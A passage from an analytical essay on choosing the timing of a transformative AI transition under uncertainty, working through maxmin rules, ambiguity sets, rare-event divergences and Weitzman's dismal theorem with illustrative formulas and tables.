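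Such a shortfall doesn't necessarily change the launch date. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth 1/100,000 as much as the best feasible one could still be very good by present standards. If the best feasible future is worth 10^22 years, that fraction is worth 10^17 years, and the best delay is still 39 years.

The launch date does change if waiting changes the size of the shortfall. If better institutions or moral reflection raised V by 0.1 percent for each year of delay, this would offset half of a 0.2 percent background hazard and lengthen the delay from 39 years to 72. If V instead fell by 0.2 percent a year, perhaps because power was becoming more concentrated, the effective hazard would double and the delay would be nine years. A planner who takes MacAskill's argument seriously should therefore spend less effort on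 how good the future will be and more on whether a later launch would make it better, though there is no obvious way to measure either.

### Futures worse than extinction

If the planner allows V to be negative, survival becomes the bad outcome when it is. Suppose V is −100. Launching today is then worth −80, and launching in 39 years is worth −84, because safety work during a wait with little background hazard has made the terrible future more likely. Higher values of δ and p0 now raise the expected value of a launch, so the worst case moves to the lowest δ, the lowest p0 and the highest g.

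If the range for V includes both positive and negative values, a maxmin planner evaluates every launch date using the negative end. As long as the years before the launch are worth having, never launching is then better than launching on any date. The higher values in the range don't affect the decision, however large they are.

V is an average over everything that might follow a successful transition, so a small chance of a terrible future doesn't make it negative. If a good future is worth 100 and a terrible one is worth −1,000, V is positive as long as the terrible one has a probability below about 9 percent. A planner can therefore count terrible futures as possible outcomes and still launch, provided their probability is limited. If the planner allows every probability distribution over the outcomes, the worst case is a certain terrible future, which rules out launching.

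In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) shows that cautious reasoning can favour extinction even when the expected value of the future is clearly positive. In his example, humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion years in great happiness, worth 10^19, and a one in ten million chance of lasting a billion years in misery, worth −10^19. Most of the remaining probability is on mediocre or shorter futures. Anyone maximising expected value would choose to prevent extinction.

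Pettigrew then applies a rule from Buchak that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Under this rule, a moderately risk-averse person should prefer a charity that hastens a painless extinction. Such a person would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species of bird than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. At about that level of aversion, the weight on the happy future falls to roughly one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to one in 6.7 million. Pettigrew does not endorse the conclusion, and notes that many people will take it as a reason to reject the assumptions behind it.

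A maxmin planner who trusted those probabilities would have no such problem, because maxmin adds no risk aversion within a distribution. But the planner would have to be confident that the happy future was more likely than the miserable one. Both probabilities are guesses, and a hundredfold error in their ratio would bring V close to zero.

It also matters whether the planner treats a miserable future as a kind of success or a kind of failure. Existential catastrophe includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so a planner can reasonably count such a future under p0 and give failure a negative value, D. With v small enough to ignore, the planner then launches when the risk has fallen to

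p* = [δ/(g + δ)] × V/(V − D)

If the average failure is as bad as success is good (D = −V), the acceptable risk halves and the delay grows from 39 years to 74. The planner still launches eventually, because safety work in the model makes the terrible outcome less likely. This treatment is right only if safety work actually has that effect. Alignment research might prevent an AI from enslaving people but do nothing to stop a small group from using an obedient AI to enslave them.

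### Facts and values in one range

The number of habitable stars and the rate of extinction after the transition are empirical questions, even if they are hard to answer. Whether a life that begins in a million years counts as much as one today is a moral question, and whether a digital mind has experiences that matter seems to be partly empirical and partly moral. Thorstad separates the empirical dispute from the moral one by accepting, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives make the world better, and disputing only how many lives there will be.

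Moral choices can affect the date much more than the empirical estimates do. Suppose the transition ends all danger and the planner discounts future value by 1 percent a year. The formula then includes the discount rate alongside δ, and V becomes a discounted sum. If life after the transition is no better than now, the best delay is 58 years, but if it is twice as good, it is best to launch today. Without discounting, the best delay is 39 years in both cases. Bostrom finds a similar reversal in his model, where discounting delays the launch if life afterward is only longer and hastens it if life is also much better.

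How much better life could be depends partly on another value judgment. Houlden (2024) summarises and extends a paper by the economist Chad Jones, *The AI Dilemma*, in which people get their welfare from consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times annual consumption per person. In two of Jones's three versions, extra consumption matters less and less, and no amount of it could raise that figure above 7 in one version or 6.5 in the other. Unlimited wealth would therefore make a year at most 17 percent better, which gives a delay of 31 years with a 1 percent discount rate. In the remaining version, welfare can rise without limit, and if AI could bring infinite growth, a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it.

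The choice of population ethics changes δ as well as V. If only people now alive count, as in Bostrom's 2026 model, their death rate replaces δ, and V is the 1,400 years that each might live. With p0 at 20 percent and g at 2 percent, the planner then launches today, but waits 39 years if everyone who might ever live counts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't support putting both moral views into the ambiguity set when the planner is unsure which is right, because their planner has many probability distributions but only one way of valuing outcomes. The maxmin choice would also depend on the units used for each view. Suppose launching now is worth 80 and waiting 84 on one view, while on the other they are worth 90 and 86. The maxmin planner waits. But the second view's values could equally well be expressed in units ten times larger, as 9.0 and 8.6, and then the planner launches, even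 though neither view has changed. Two empirical models that both measure value in lives don't have this problem, but moral views have no agreed common unit.

Buchak, whom Pettigrew quotes, also sees an asymmetry between attitudes to risk and values. She thinks people choosing for a stranger should by default avoid risks that a sizable minority would refuse, but that no particular set of values is a similar default. For example, someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance can go by what most people like. If this is right, caution about probabilities doesn't justify letting the most pessimistic moral view override the others.

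Ord has written about two other methods for handling moral uncertainty. One weights each moral view's assessment of the options by how credible the planner finds that view, which still requires a common unit. The other imagines a parliament where each view is represented by delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A planner who wants to keep the maxmin rule for factual uncertainty can find the best date under each moral view separately, then use one of these methods, or an ordinary political process, to choose between the dates.

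## Combining the ranges into one set

After setting a range for each rate, a planner still has to decide which combinations of values to include. This choice can change the launch date even if the ranges stay the same.

Suppose the planner consults two experts, who agree that p0 is 20 percent. Expert A expects a slow-moving world, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 2 percent a year. Expert B expects a fast-moving world, with a hazard of 1 percent and progress of 10 percent. By the formula for T*, A would wait 72 years and B would wait 8. The table gives the value of several launch dates under each expert's view and under a mixture of B's hazard and A's progress rate. The figures are illustrative, and V is again 100.

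| Launch date | Expert A | Expert B | B's hazard with A's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Year 8 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 76.6 |
| Year 12 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 74.7 |
| Year 72 | 88.6 | 48.7 | 46.4 |

If the ambiguity set contains only the two experts' models, the maxmin planner launches in about year 12. A's model gives the lower value for earlier launches and B's gives the lower value for later ones, so the worst-case value is highest where the two models give the same value.

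If the planner instead records a range for each rate and combines the ranges into a box, the hazard runs from 0.1 to 1 percent and progress from 2 to 10 percent. The worst corner is the mixture in the last column, where waiting loses value from the first year, so the planner launches today. Neither expert holds that combination of views, and both would advise waiting at least eight years. Launching today instead of in year 12 loses 3.3 points whichever expert is right.

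The box is sometimes reasonable, however. If A is an alignment researcher and B is a biosecurity specialist, the planner has good reason to trust A about progress and B about the hazard. The corner is then the most credible combination in the set, even though nobody proposed it. If A and B are both generalists with different views of how the world works, combining A's estimate of progress with B's estimate of the hazard makes much less sense. A planner therefore needs to know why the experts disagree, as well as by how much.

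Published estimates rarely show which values belong together. Ord's figures concern the hazard and Gan's concern progress, so a planner who relies on them may end up with a box by default. A better survey would ask each expert for all the rates.

Keeping the two models separate also exposes the planner to the repeated delays that Auster and Kellner describe, which a box avoids. The planner launches in less than two years with foresight, but without it follows model A until year 72, when launching is worth only 48.7 if model B is correct.

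### Linking hazard and progress

One reason to reject the corner is that the hazard and the rate of alignment progress may have a common cause, such as the general pace of technology. Faster advances in biology and computing could make engineered pandemics easier to cause while also giving safety researchers better tools. A high hazard would then usually come with fast alignment progress.

If the pace of technology multiplies both rates by the same factor, the best delay shrinks by that factor. At five times the pace, Expert A's hazard is 0.5 percent and progress is 10 percent, and the best delay falls from 72 years to 14. The pace doesn't affect whether to wait at all, because that depends on the ratio of g to δ. When p0 is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the ratio is above four. It is 20 for A and 10 for B, but only 2 at the corner of the box.

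A planner can impose the link by setting a minimum for this ratio and removing every combination below it from the box.

| Combinations admitted | Best delay | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| The whole box | none | 80.0 |
| Progress at least 5 times the hazard | 5 years | 80.3 |
| Progress at least 10 times the hazard | 14 years | 82.6 |
| Only the two experts' models | 12 years | 83.3 |

The third set is larger than the fourth but gives a later date. It includes a model with a hazard of 0.2 percent and progress of 2 percent. Under that model, year 12 has a lower value than under B's model, and the best choice is to wait until year 39. Waiting a little past year 12 therefore raises the worst-case value.

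An even tighter link would put every admissible model on the straight line from A to B, so that progress rises linearly with the hazard. This again gives 12 years. For any launch date, the outcome under an intermediate model is at least as good as the outcome under the worse of A and B, so including the intermediate models doesn't change the worst case.

The link between high hazard and fast progress is a conjecture, and a different common cause would reverse it. Hostility between major powers could raise the risk of nuclear and biological war while making governments less willing to share safety research. High hazard would then come with slow progress, and the planner ought to take that corner of the ranges seriously. Some hazards, such as a nuclear war fought with existing weapons, may hardly depend on the pace of technology. A planner who sets a minimum ratio of progress to hazard is claiming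 to know that the mechanism behind the conjectured link outweighs the effect of hostility, and needs evidence for that claim.

### Sets built from experts and sets built around a best guess

A box treats all its combinations alike. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that this equal treatment, together with the exclusive focus on the worst case, can make robust methods too conservative in practice. Researchers responded by working with sets of probability distributions, which let a planner give a bad combination some probability without having to consider the case where it is certain. The two experts can illustrate all four common ways to build such a set. For comparison, a planner who gives A and B equal probability and maximises expected value launches in year 11.

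The convex hull requires the least from the planner. Each expert supplies a distribution over the unknown rates, and the set consists of those distributions and every weighted average of them. To find the lowest expected value for each launch date, the planner needs to check only the experts' own distributions, because averaging never lowers the worst case. In the example, each expert is certain of one model, so the hull of A and B gives year 12, the same as the two models alone.

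The hull never combines B's hazard with A's progress. Its weakness is that the result depends on whom the planner asks. Twenty experts who agree with A have no more influence than one, but a single newcomer whose estimates are at the corner moves the launch to today. Using the hull also means assuming that the truth lies among the experts' opinions, so it gives no protection if they all share a mistake.

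Contamination allows for such a mistake by starting from a reference distribution, the planner's best guess, and letting a small share of the probability go elsewhere. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, write the set as

Γ = {(1 − ε)π0 + εq, for every q in Q}

where π0 is the reference distribution, ε is the share that may be wrong, and Q is the class of distributions that might replace it. For each date, the worst expected value is (1 − ε) times the value under the reference plus ε times the lowest value in Q.

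Suppose the reference gives A and B equal probability, ε is 10 percent, and Q contains everything in the box. The worst case then gives the corner a tenth of the probability, and the planner launches in about year 10, only a year earlier than without any contamination. With the box alone, the same corner brings the launch forward to today, because the planner has to treat it as certain.

The result depends heavily on Q. If Q includes hazards of any size, the contaminated share of every wait is worth nothing, while launching today is still worth 80 because p0 is known. The best date stays at year 11 until ε reaches about 4 percent, then jumps to today. If Q also includes certainty that any launch will fail, the contaminated share is worth nothing on every date, including today, and the best date is year 11 however large ε is. A planner who allows for "anything else" may therefore get an extreme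 answer or no change at all. Watson and Holmes note that statisticians usually restrict Q, for example to distributions with a single peak.

Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, offers a different way to limit departures from the reference. For an alternative distribution π it is

Σ π(θ) × ln[π(θ)/π0(θ)]

summed over the possible values θ. This is the average logarithm of how much likelier the alternative makes each value, with the average taken under the alternative itself. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. The planner supplies a reference and a radius C, and admits every distribution whose relative entropy is at most C. The worst member of the set shifts probability towards the values where the chosen date does badly.

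With equal odds on A and B and a radius of 0.1, the probability of either model can range from 28 to 72 percent. That range is already wide enough to give year 12, the same date as the hull. No radius would produce the box's answer, because the reference gives the corner zero probability, and any distribution that gave it more would have infinite relative entropy.

This is a serious limitation if the reference came from a list of scenarios or a small sample. *Ambiguity set and learning via Bregman and Wasserstein* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which an entropy set around a distribution on separate points leaves out every continuous distribution. A planner who listed only hazards of 0.1 and 0.2 percent could not consider 0.15 percent, let alone 0.4 percent.

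A Wasserstein set avoids this problem. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The planner supplies a reference distribution, a radius, and a way to measure how far apart two values are. The set contains every distribution within the radius of the reference, including ones that put probability on values the reference omits.

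Suppose a percentage point of hazard counts the same as a percentage point of progress, the radius is 0.1 points, and probability cannot leave the box. The most damaging change within that radius is to raise the hazard in A's model. Because A has half the probability, its hazard can rise by 0.2 points, to 0.3 percent, and the planner launches in year 9. A radius of 0.45 points can move all of A's half to the corner, which gives year 4, and at about 2.5 points the planner launches today. These results follow the general pattern in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), where a radius of zero gives the reference distribution alone and a large enough radius gives the plain worst case over all the values in the range.

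As this example shows, a Wasserstein set can include combinations that no expert believes. According to *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019), protecting against unrealistic distributions can lead to worse decisions than necessary, and some researchers add constraints to exclude them. The planner could require progress to be at least ten times the hazard. The hazard in A's model could then rise only to 0.2 percent unless progress rose too, and a radius of 0.1 points would give year 10.

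The other weakness is that the planner has to choose how to measure distances between parameter values. On an ordinary scale, the step from 0.2 to 0.4 percent is a tenth as long as the step from 2 to 4 percent, but on a logarithmic scale the two are equal. The planner also has to decide how large a change in g counts as equal to a given change in δ. These choices affect the date, and no fact about the world settles them.

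### What an entropy limit does to rare events

An entropy radius can look modest and still permit enormous changes in small probabilities. If the reference gives an event probability p, raising it to q takes a relative entropy of

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Raising a probability from 1 percent to 8 percent requires a radius of about 0.1, because the first term is roughly 0.17 and the second is roughly −0.07. The next table gives the highest probability that a radius of 0.1 allows.

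| Probability in the reference | Highest probability in the set | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 26% | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 8% | 8 times |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | about 225 times |
| 0.0001% | 1.2% | about 12,000 times |

An event with a one in a million chance can become likelier than one in a hundred, because the relative entropy required depends on the logarithm of the increase in probability. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) shows that conditioning a distribution on an event of probability p, which makes the event certain, takes a relative entropy of −ln p. This is 4.6 for a 1 percent event and 9.2 for a 0.01 percent event, so the second requires only twice as much although it is a hundred times rarer.

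Suppose the planner in the running example is 99 percent confident that the hazard is 0.2 percent a year, but gives a 1 percent chance to a hazard of 10 percent a year. Progress is 2 percent and p0 is 20 percent. Under the reference distribution, the best delay is still 39 years. An entropy radius of 0.1 raises the chance of the extreme hazard to 8 percent. A wait of about 39 years is then worth only 77.4, and the planner launches today. Even if the reference distribution gave the extreme hazard a one in 400 chance, the same radius would be just enough to make the planner launch immediately.

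Someone might defend the result by pointing out that people are bad at estimating small probabilities, so the set ought to allow for large proportional errors. That is fair for a probability that came from a quick guess. But the radius makes no distinction between such a guess and a probability with solid evidence behind it, such as the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact. It also depends on what the planner happened to write down, since the worst case would ignore the extreme hazard entirely if the reference had left it out. (If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, an entropy set can even have an infinitely bad worst case.)

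One alternative is Rényi divergence. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) uses it for quantities that depend on the tails of a distribution. In one version, the planner takes the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio instead of the average of the logarithms, which gives much more weight to a few very large ratios. At a radius of 0.1, a 1 percent probability can rise only to 4.2 percent and a 0.01 percent probability to about 0.3 percent. The planner with the extreme hazard would wait about 37 years instead of launching today.

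This doesn't prove that Rényi divergence is better, because the same radius describes a smaller set under it. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) finds that relative entropy gives tighter bounds for typical events and Rényi divergence for sufficiently rare ones, and recommends computing both bounds and using the smaller. It is more worrying for the planner that a technical choice between two measures can determine whether to launch now or wait for decades.

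A Wasserstein limit treats rare events differently again, because how much an event's probability can grow depends on how far the event is from the values the planner expects. The extreme hazard in the example is 9.8 percentage points from the ordinary one, so a radius of 0.05 points lets at most about half a percent of the probability move there, whether the event began at 1 percent or at 0.01 percent. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) favours Wasserstein sets for rare events that either happen or don't, because the resulting decisions stay robust when such an event occurs.

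### How large the set should be

Every set built around a best guess needs a number for its size. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, doubt that anyone can choose an entropy radius by intuition, because entropy neighbourhoods are so abstract. They suggest setting limits on a quantity of interest instead. A planner can understand a limit of 0.2 percent on the average hazard, but hardly anyone could say from experience whether a relative entropy of 0.1 is large.

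Statisticians usually use data to choose a set large enough to contain the true distribution in, say, 95 percent of samples, and shrink it as the data accumulate. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the reference approaches the truth and the radius falls to zero, the problem eventually becomes ordinary expected-value maximisation. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) finds that properly calibrated Wasserstein sets can serve as such confidence sets, while entropy sets typically cannot.

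For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual 95 percent confidence set after n independent trials corresponds roughly to an entropy radius of 1.92/n, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to about 19 trials. A planner who picked 0.1 because it sounded cautious would be claiming as much evidence as 19 comparable launches could provide, when there have been none.

Robert and Rousseau show that a fixed entropy radius around a very concentrated reference distribution gives a small set and hence a false impression of robustness. An overconfident forecaster therefore gets a narrower set when the planner would want a wider one. For a bell-shaped distribution, a radius of 0.1 lets the average move by 0.45 standard deviations. If a forecaster puts the hazard at 0.2 percent, the average can rise to about 0.245 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but only to 0.2045 percent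 with a standard deviation of 0.01 points.

Economists have tried to give the radius a more concrete meaning. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, ask which alternative models a decision-maker could have ruled out with the data available. They compare the reference model with the worst-case model that a given amount of caution produces. A statistician who starts with equal odds on the two models picks the likelier one from a data record of fixed length, and the detection-error probability is the chance that this choice is wrong. If it is close to 50 percent, the statistician cannot tell the models apart, and the decision-maker has reason to worry about the alternative. If it is close to zero, the decision-maker could already have ruled the alternative out.

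Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a record of 200 quarters. The chance of error is 24 percent when the worst-case model shifts average growth by 0.1 standard deviations of the quarterly shocks, 8 percent when the shift is 0.2, and 0.2 percent when it is 0.4. They conclude that shifts somewhat below 0.2 are hard to detect and shifts of 0.4 are easy.

The planner can apply the same test to the background hazard, using the 81 years since 1945 as the record. Suppose the reference hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the statistician chooses the lower hazard if the world survives and the higher one if it doesn't. The chance of error is 40 percent when the alternative hazard is 0.4 percent a year, 26 percent when it is 1 percent, and 10 percent when it is 2.6 percent. A planner who excluded only alternatives with a chance of error below 10 percent would have to include hazards as high as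 2.6 percent, and in the running example would then launch immediately.

The test excludes no values of p0 or g. There have been no transitions, so every pair of values has a detection-error probability of 50 percent. The method suits investors and central banks, whose long records still leave some doubt, but it gives a planner with almost no record a nearly unlimited set.

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) lets the size of the set depend on how much is at stake. Hill imagines a governor whose experts put the chance that fumes from a proposed factory will reach nearby maize fields at no more than one in 100,000. The governor accepts that figure and approves the factory. A second proposal, for genetically modified maize, has the same chance of spreading pollen to those fields, but its benefits and possible damage are both a thousand times greater. The governor hesitates over this one,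 which Hill thinks is reasonable, because a person can be confident enough in an estimate to risk a poor harvest on it but not confident enough to risk something much worse.

Hill represents this with nested sets of distributions. A small set contains only distributions that agree with many of the decision-maker's probability judgments, including tentative ones. Larger sets also include distributions that conflict with the tentative judgments but agree with those held more confidently. A function called the cautiousness coefficient assigns a set to each level of stakes, and the decision-maker applies the maxmin rule to that set.

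An urn example shows why a single set won't do. The urn holds a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. One bet pays $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. If the governor trusts the advisers, the bet's lowest expected value is $9,989.90, so it is worth taking. A second bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. If the governor relies only on what is certain, the chance of red could be 1 percent, which would give the second bet an expected loss of $100,000. The governor can therefore accept the first bet and refuse the second. Under ordinary maxmin, multiplying every payoff by a thousand never changes which option is preferred, so it rules out this pair of choices. The pair violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition of certainty-independence.

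Hill measures the stakes of an option by its worst possible consequence. For the planner, the worst possible consequence of every launch date is an existential catastrophe, so every date calls for the same set, presumably the largest one. Hill's rule then becomes the maxmin rule with very wide ranges. It gives a reason to use wide ranges, but it doesn't help the planner choose between dates any more than the maxmin rule does.

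The nested sets do have the advantage of not requiring repeated trials. Climate scientists already report something similar to them. The slides for Hill (2025), *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel's best estimate is 3 °C, and it has high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4 °C. It also has high confidence that the figure is almost certainly above 1.5 °C, but only moderate confidence that it is very likely below 5 °C. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, examine how a formal decision rule could use such statements. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, connects confidence to the weight of evidence, which can differ greatly between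 two people who hold the same probability.

A panel on existential risk could report the same way. It might have high confidence that the risk from natural hazards is below 1 in 14,000 a year, because the survival record supports that bound, and low confidence in any ceiling on the risk from engineered pandemics. The planner would then know which limits to drop first as the stakes rise. But the panel could not check its confidence against measurements, as climate scientists can. Even in climate science the practice is contested. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, answer a critic who advised against adopting their more systematic version.

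The contamination share, ε, may be the easiest size to judge without repeated launches. It is the probability that the best guess is badly wrong, and the planner can estimate it from how often confident expert forecasts about new technologies have failed completely. A failure rate of one in ten suggests an ε of about 10 percent. Those forecasts concerned other questions, so the rate may not carry over, and it doesn't help the planner decide what to put in Q.

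Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, build their set of probabilities in two steps because they regard every model as an approximation. A planner could similarly list complete models, such as A's and B's, and then allow for small errors around each. This keeps each expert's hazard paired with that expert's progress rate, while admitting that neither expert is exactly right. The planner could still include the corner of the box, with a limited probability, if they think the link between hazard and progress might fail.

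## Whether fat tails make the worst case unbounded

A planner who puts no limit on the background hazard may face a very bad worst case, but in the basic model it can't be infinitely bad, because every launch date is worth between 0 and V. An unbounded worst case requires unbounded losses as well as a fat tail.

### Payoffs with a floor

If δ has no upper limit, every delay is worth zero in the worst case, so the maxmin planner launches today for any p0 below 1. This holds even when p0 is 99.99 percent and launching is worth 0.01 out of 100. The same happens if the lowest g is zero.

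If p0 might be exactly 1 and g might be zero, every date has a worst case of zero, so the maxmin rule can't rank them. The dates also tie if p0 might be 1 and δ is unlimited. In either case, the planner needs a second rule, such as choosing the date with the highest expected value.

None of this depends on fat tails, because a range assigns no probabilities and so has no tail. Tails matter once the planner uses a distribution, but even then a fat tail in the hazard has a limited effect. Suppose the planner gives δ a Lévy distribution with a median of 0.001 percent a year. This distribution's tail is so fat that its average is infinite. The chance of surviving T years, averaged over all possible hazards, is exp(−√(2cT)), where c is about 0.455 times the median. This gives 98.7 percent for 20 years and 96 percent for 180.

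With p0 at 20 percent and g at 2 percent, the best delay is about 180 years, even though the average hazard is infinite. The extreme hazards destroy their share of the possible worlds almost immediately and then do no more harm. The loss from the first day of waiting is more than ten times the gain, so a planner who looked only one day ahead would launch immediately. Over 180 years, however, the gain from safety work is much larger than the total loss.

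### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes a problem in which the expected loss is infinite. He asks how much consumption people should give up today to provide one extra unit, with certainty, about two centuries from now. Present consumption is 1, future consumption is c, and the growth rate y is the logarithm of c. His argument for what he calls the dismal theorem has four steps.

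1. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people. Its value, the marginal utility, is c^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as today.
2. If y follows a bell curve with a known mean and spread, the average marginal utility is finite. Marginal utility is exp(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls, but the probability of such low values shrinks even faster.
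3. Nobody knows the spread, s. Suppose people start with a distribution for s proportional to s^(−k) and update it on n observations. Averaging over the remaining possibilities turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of y, with exponent n + k.
4. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average marginal utility is infinite. More data raise n, but no finite n is enough.

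An unknown spread produces this kind of tail not just for the bell curve but for a wide class of starting distributions, including some that would rule out unlimited losses if the spread were known.

The infinity can come from a very remote part of the tail. If n + k is 30, η is 2 and ordinary fluctuations are small, probability multiplied by marginal utility starts its final, unlimited rise only when consumption has fallen to about one three-millionth of its present level. Probably no formula for marginal utility means much at that level.

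For climate change, Weitzman compares the unknown spread to climate sensitivity. From 22 studies and an allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases, he roughly estimates a 5 percent chance that doubling those gases eventually causes more than 10 °C of warming, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C. He stresses that these are crude guesses and that his argument doesn't depend on them.

He makes the expected loss finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from what people would pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If η is 2 and he values civilisation, per person, at 100 times annual consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1 percent. Expected marginal utility grows without limit as this assumed value rises, and nobody knows what the value should be.

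### The replies

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain scenarios don't meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) sets out the conditions in a simpler model. Utility has to fall without limit as consumption c approaches zero, and the tail has to be fat enough relative to risk aversion η. If the probability density near zero consumption behaves like c^k, expected marginal utility is finite as long as η is less than k + 1.

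The first condition has strange implications. Suppose a $10 trillion programme could deflect an asteroid that would otherwise end all consumption. If disutility is unlimited, people should pay for it however small the chance of impact, even one in 10^1,000,000.

To test the second condition, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a k of 4.22 for all the disasters and 2.36 for declines of more than 70 percent. He concludes that with a k of 3, η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally observe. But with the estimate for the worst disasters, η would have to be only 3.36, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, takes from the economic literature. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and the disasters happened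 to single countries that could still trade with the rest of the world. The data therefore give some reason, though not a conclusive one, to doubt that the tail is fat enough.

Pindyck accepts that there are good reasons to expect fat tails but argues that infinite marginal utility makes little sense. Zero consumption usually means death, and people would pay a great deal to avoid death, but not an infinite amount. If marginal utility has any upper limit, the expected value is finite however fat the tail is.

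He compares a distribution of warming that has a fat tail with one that has a thin, exponential tail. Each gives about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5 °C. Consumption is 1/(1 + warming in °C), and η is 2. The next table gives expected marginal utility, calculated with his formulas, if marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to various levels.

| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Fat tail | Thin tail |
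|---|---|---|
| 17% of present | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 9% | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 6% | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 1% | 63 | 13.0 |
| 0.1% | 298 | 13.0 |

With the limit at 17 percent of present consumption, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, because it gives more probability to moderately bad outcomes. The last two rows use the minimum consumption levels from Weitzman's examples. Moving from one to the other multiplies the fat-tailed result by nearly five and leaves the thin-tailed result unchanged. Pindyck is right that a limit removes the infinity, but the answer can then depend heavily on the limit, as Weitzman argues.

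In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) finds some of the other objections less convincing. One is that marginal utility is infinite only for the first tiny transfer to the future, so people who can transfer consumption with certainty should transfer some of it, but not everything they have. Millner replies that climate policy can't guarantee any consumption in a catastrophe. In one of his examples, which has a standard damage formula and a fat tail that policy can't thin, expected welfare is infinitely negative under every policy if η is above 1.5.

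Millner accepts the objection to unlimited disutility. If utility has limits and one policy is strictly better than another, changing the outcomes of an event can't reverse the ranking when the event's probability is below some threshold. Millner concludes that the theorem therefore doesn't matter for policy choice, even if the lower limit on utility is a very large negative number. But the threshold can be tiny. In the running example, waiting 39 years is worth 84 and launching today is worth 80, on a scale from 0 to 100. Changing the outcomes of an event with probability ε can shift the difference by at most 200ε, so the ranking can't reverse if ε is below 2 percent. If a future worth −10,000 is also possible, the threshold falls to about 0.02 percent.

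Millner also shows that limits on each person's utility don't guarantee a limit on society's. If people's aversion to risk varies enough, a very small, extremely cautious minority can make total utility infinitely negative at low levels of consumption. So whether society's losses have a limit depends partly on how its members' preferences are combined.

### What carries over to a launch date

If the expected value of V is infinite, perhaps because the planner gives small probabilities to ever larger futures, every launch date with some chance of success has infinite expected value, and the planner can't rank the dates. If V is independent of the rates and the launch date, capping V at any finite level restores the original ranking, and the best date doesn't depend on the cap.

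The cap does matter if vast futures are more likely in some models than in others. Experts A and B from the earlier example would wait 72 and 8 years. If their models are equally probable, the best date is year 11 when V has the same average in both, year 47 when V averages ten times as much in A's model, and year 69 when it averages a hundred times as much. If only A's model has a fat enough tail, raising the cap moves the best date steadily towards year 72.

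A maxmin planner uses the lowest V, so infinite losses are a bigger problem than infinite gains. Let D again be the value of a catastrophe that is worse than extinction. The next table keeps the running example's rates and shows how the best delay depends on which catastrophes have value D, with the others worth zero.

| D | Only a failed launch | Only a background catastrophe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
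| −V | 74 years | 5 years | 39 years |
| −100V | 270 years | none | 39 years |
| −10,000V | 500 years | none | 39 years |
| Unlimited | never launch | none | no ranking |

Whether unlimited losses favour delaying the launch therefore depends on which catastrophe could cause them. They favour waiting if only a failed launch could be infinitely bad, and launching now if only a background catastrophe could be. If both are equally bad, the planner maximises the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the size of the loss makes no difference as long as it is finite.

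Pindyck similarly points out that if people would give up 10 percent of output to avoid each of 12 catastrophes considered separately, avoiding them all would cost 120 percent of output. The planner likewise can't work out the worst case for one danger and ignore the others.

### Entropy sets and heavy losses

An ambiguity set can produce an infinite worst case even if the reference distribution has a finite expected loss. An entropy set admits distributions within a chosen relative entropy C of the reference. Its worst case is finite exactly when the loss L has a finite exponential moment, meaning that the average of exp(aL) under the reference is finite for some positive a.

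A finite exponential moment is enough to keep the worst case finite. For any distribution π in the set, a standard inequality gives

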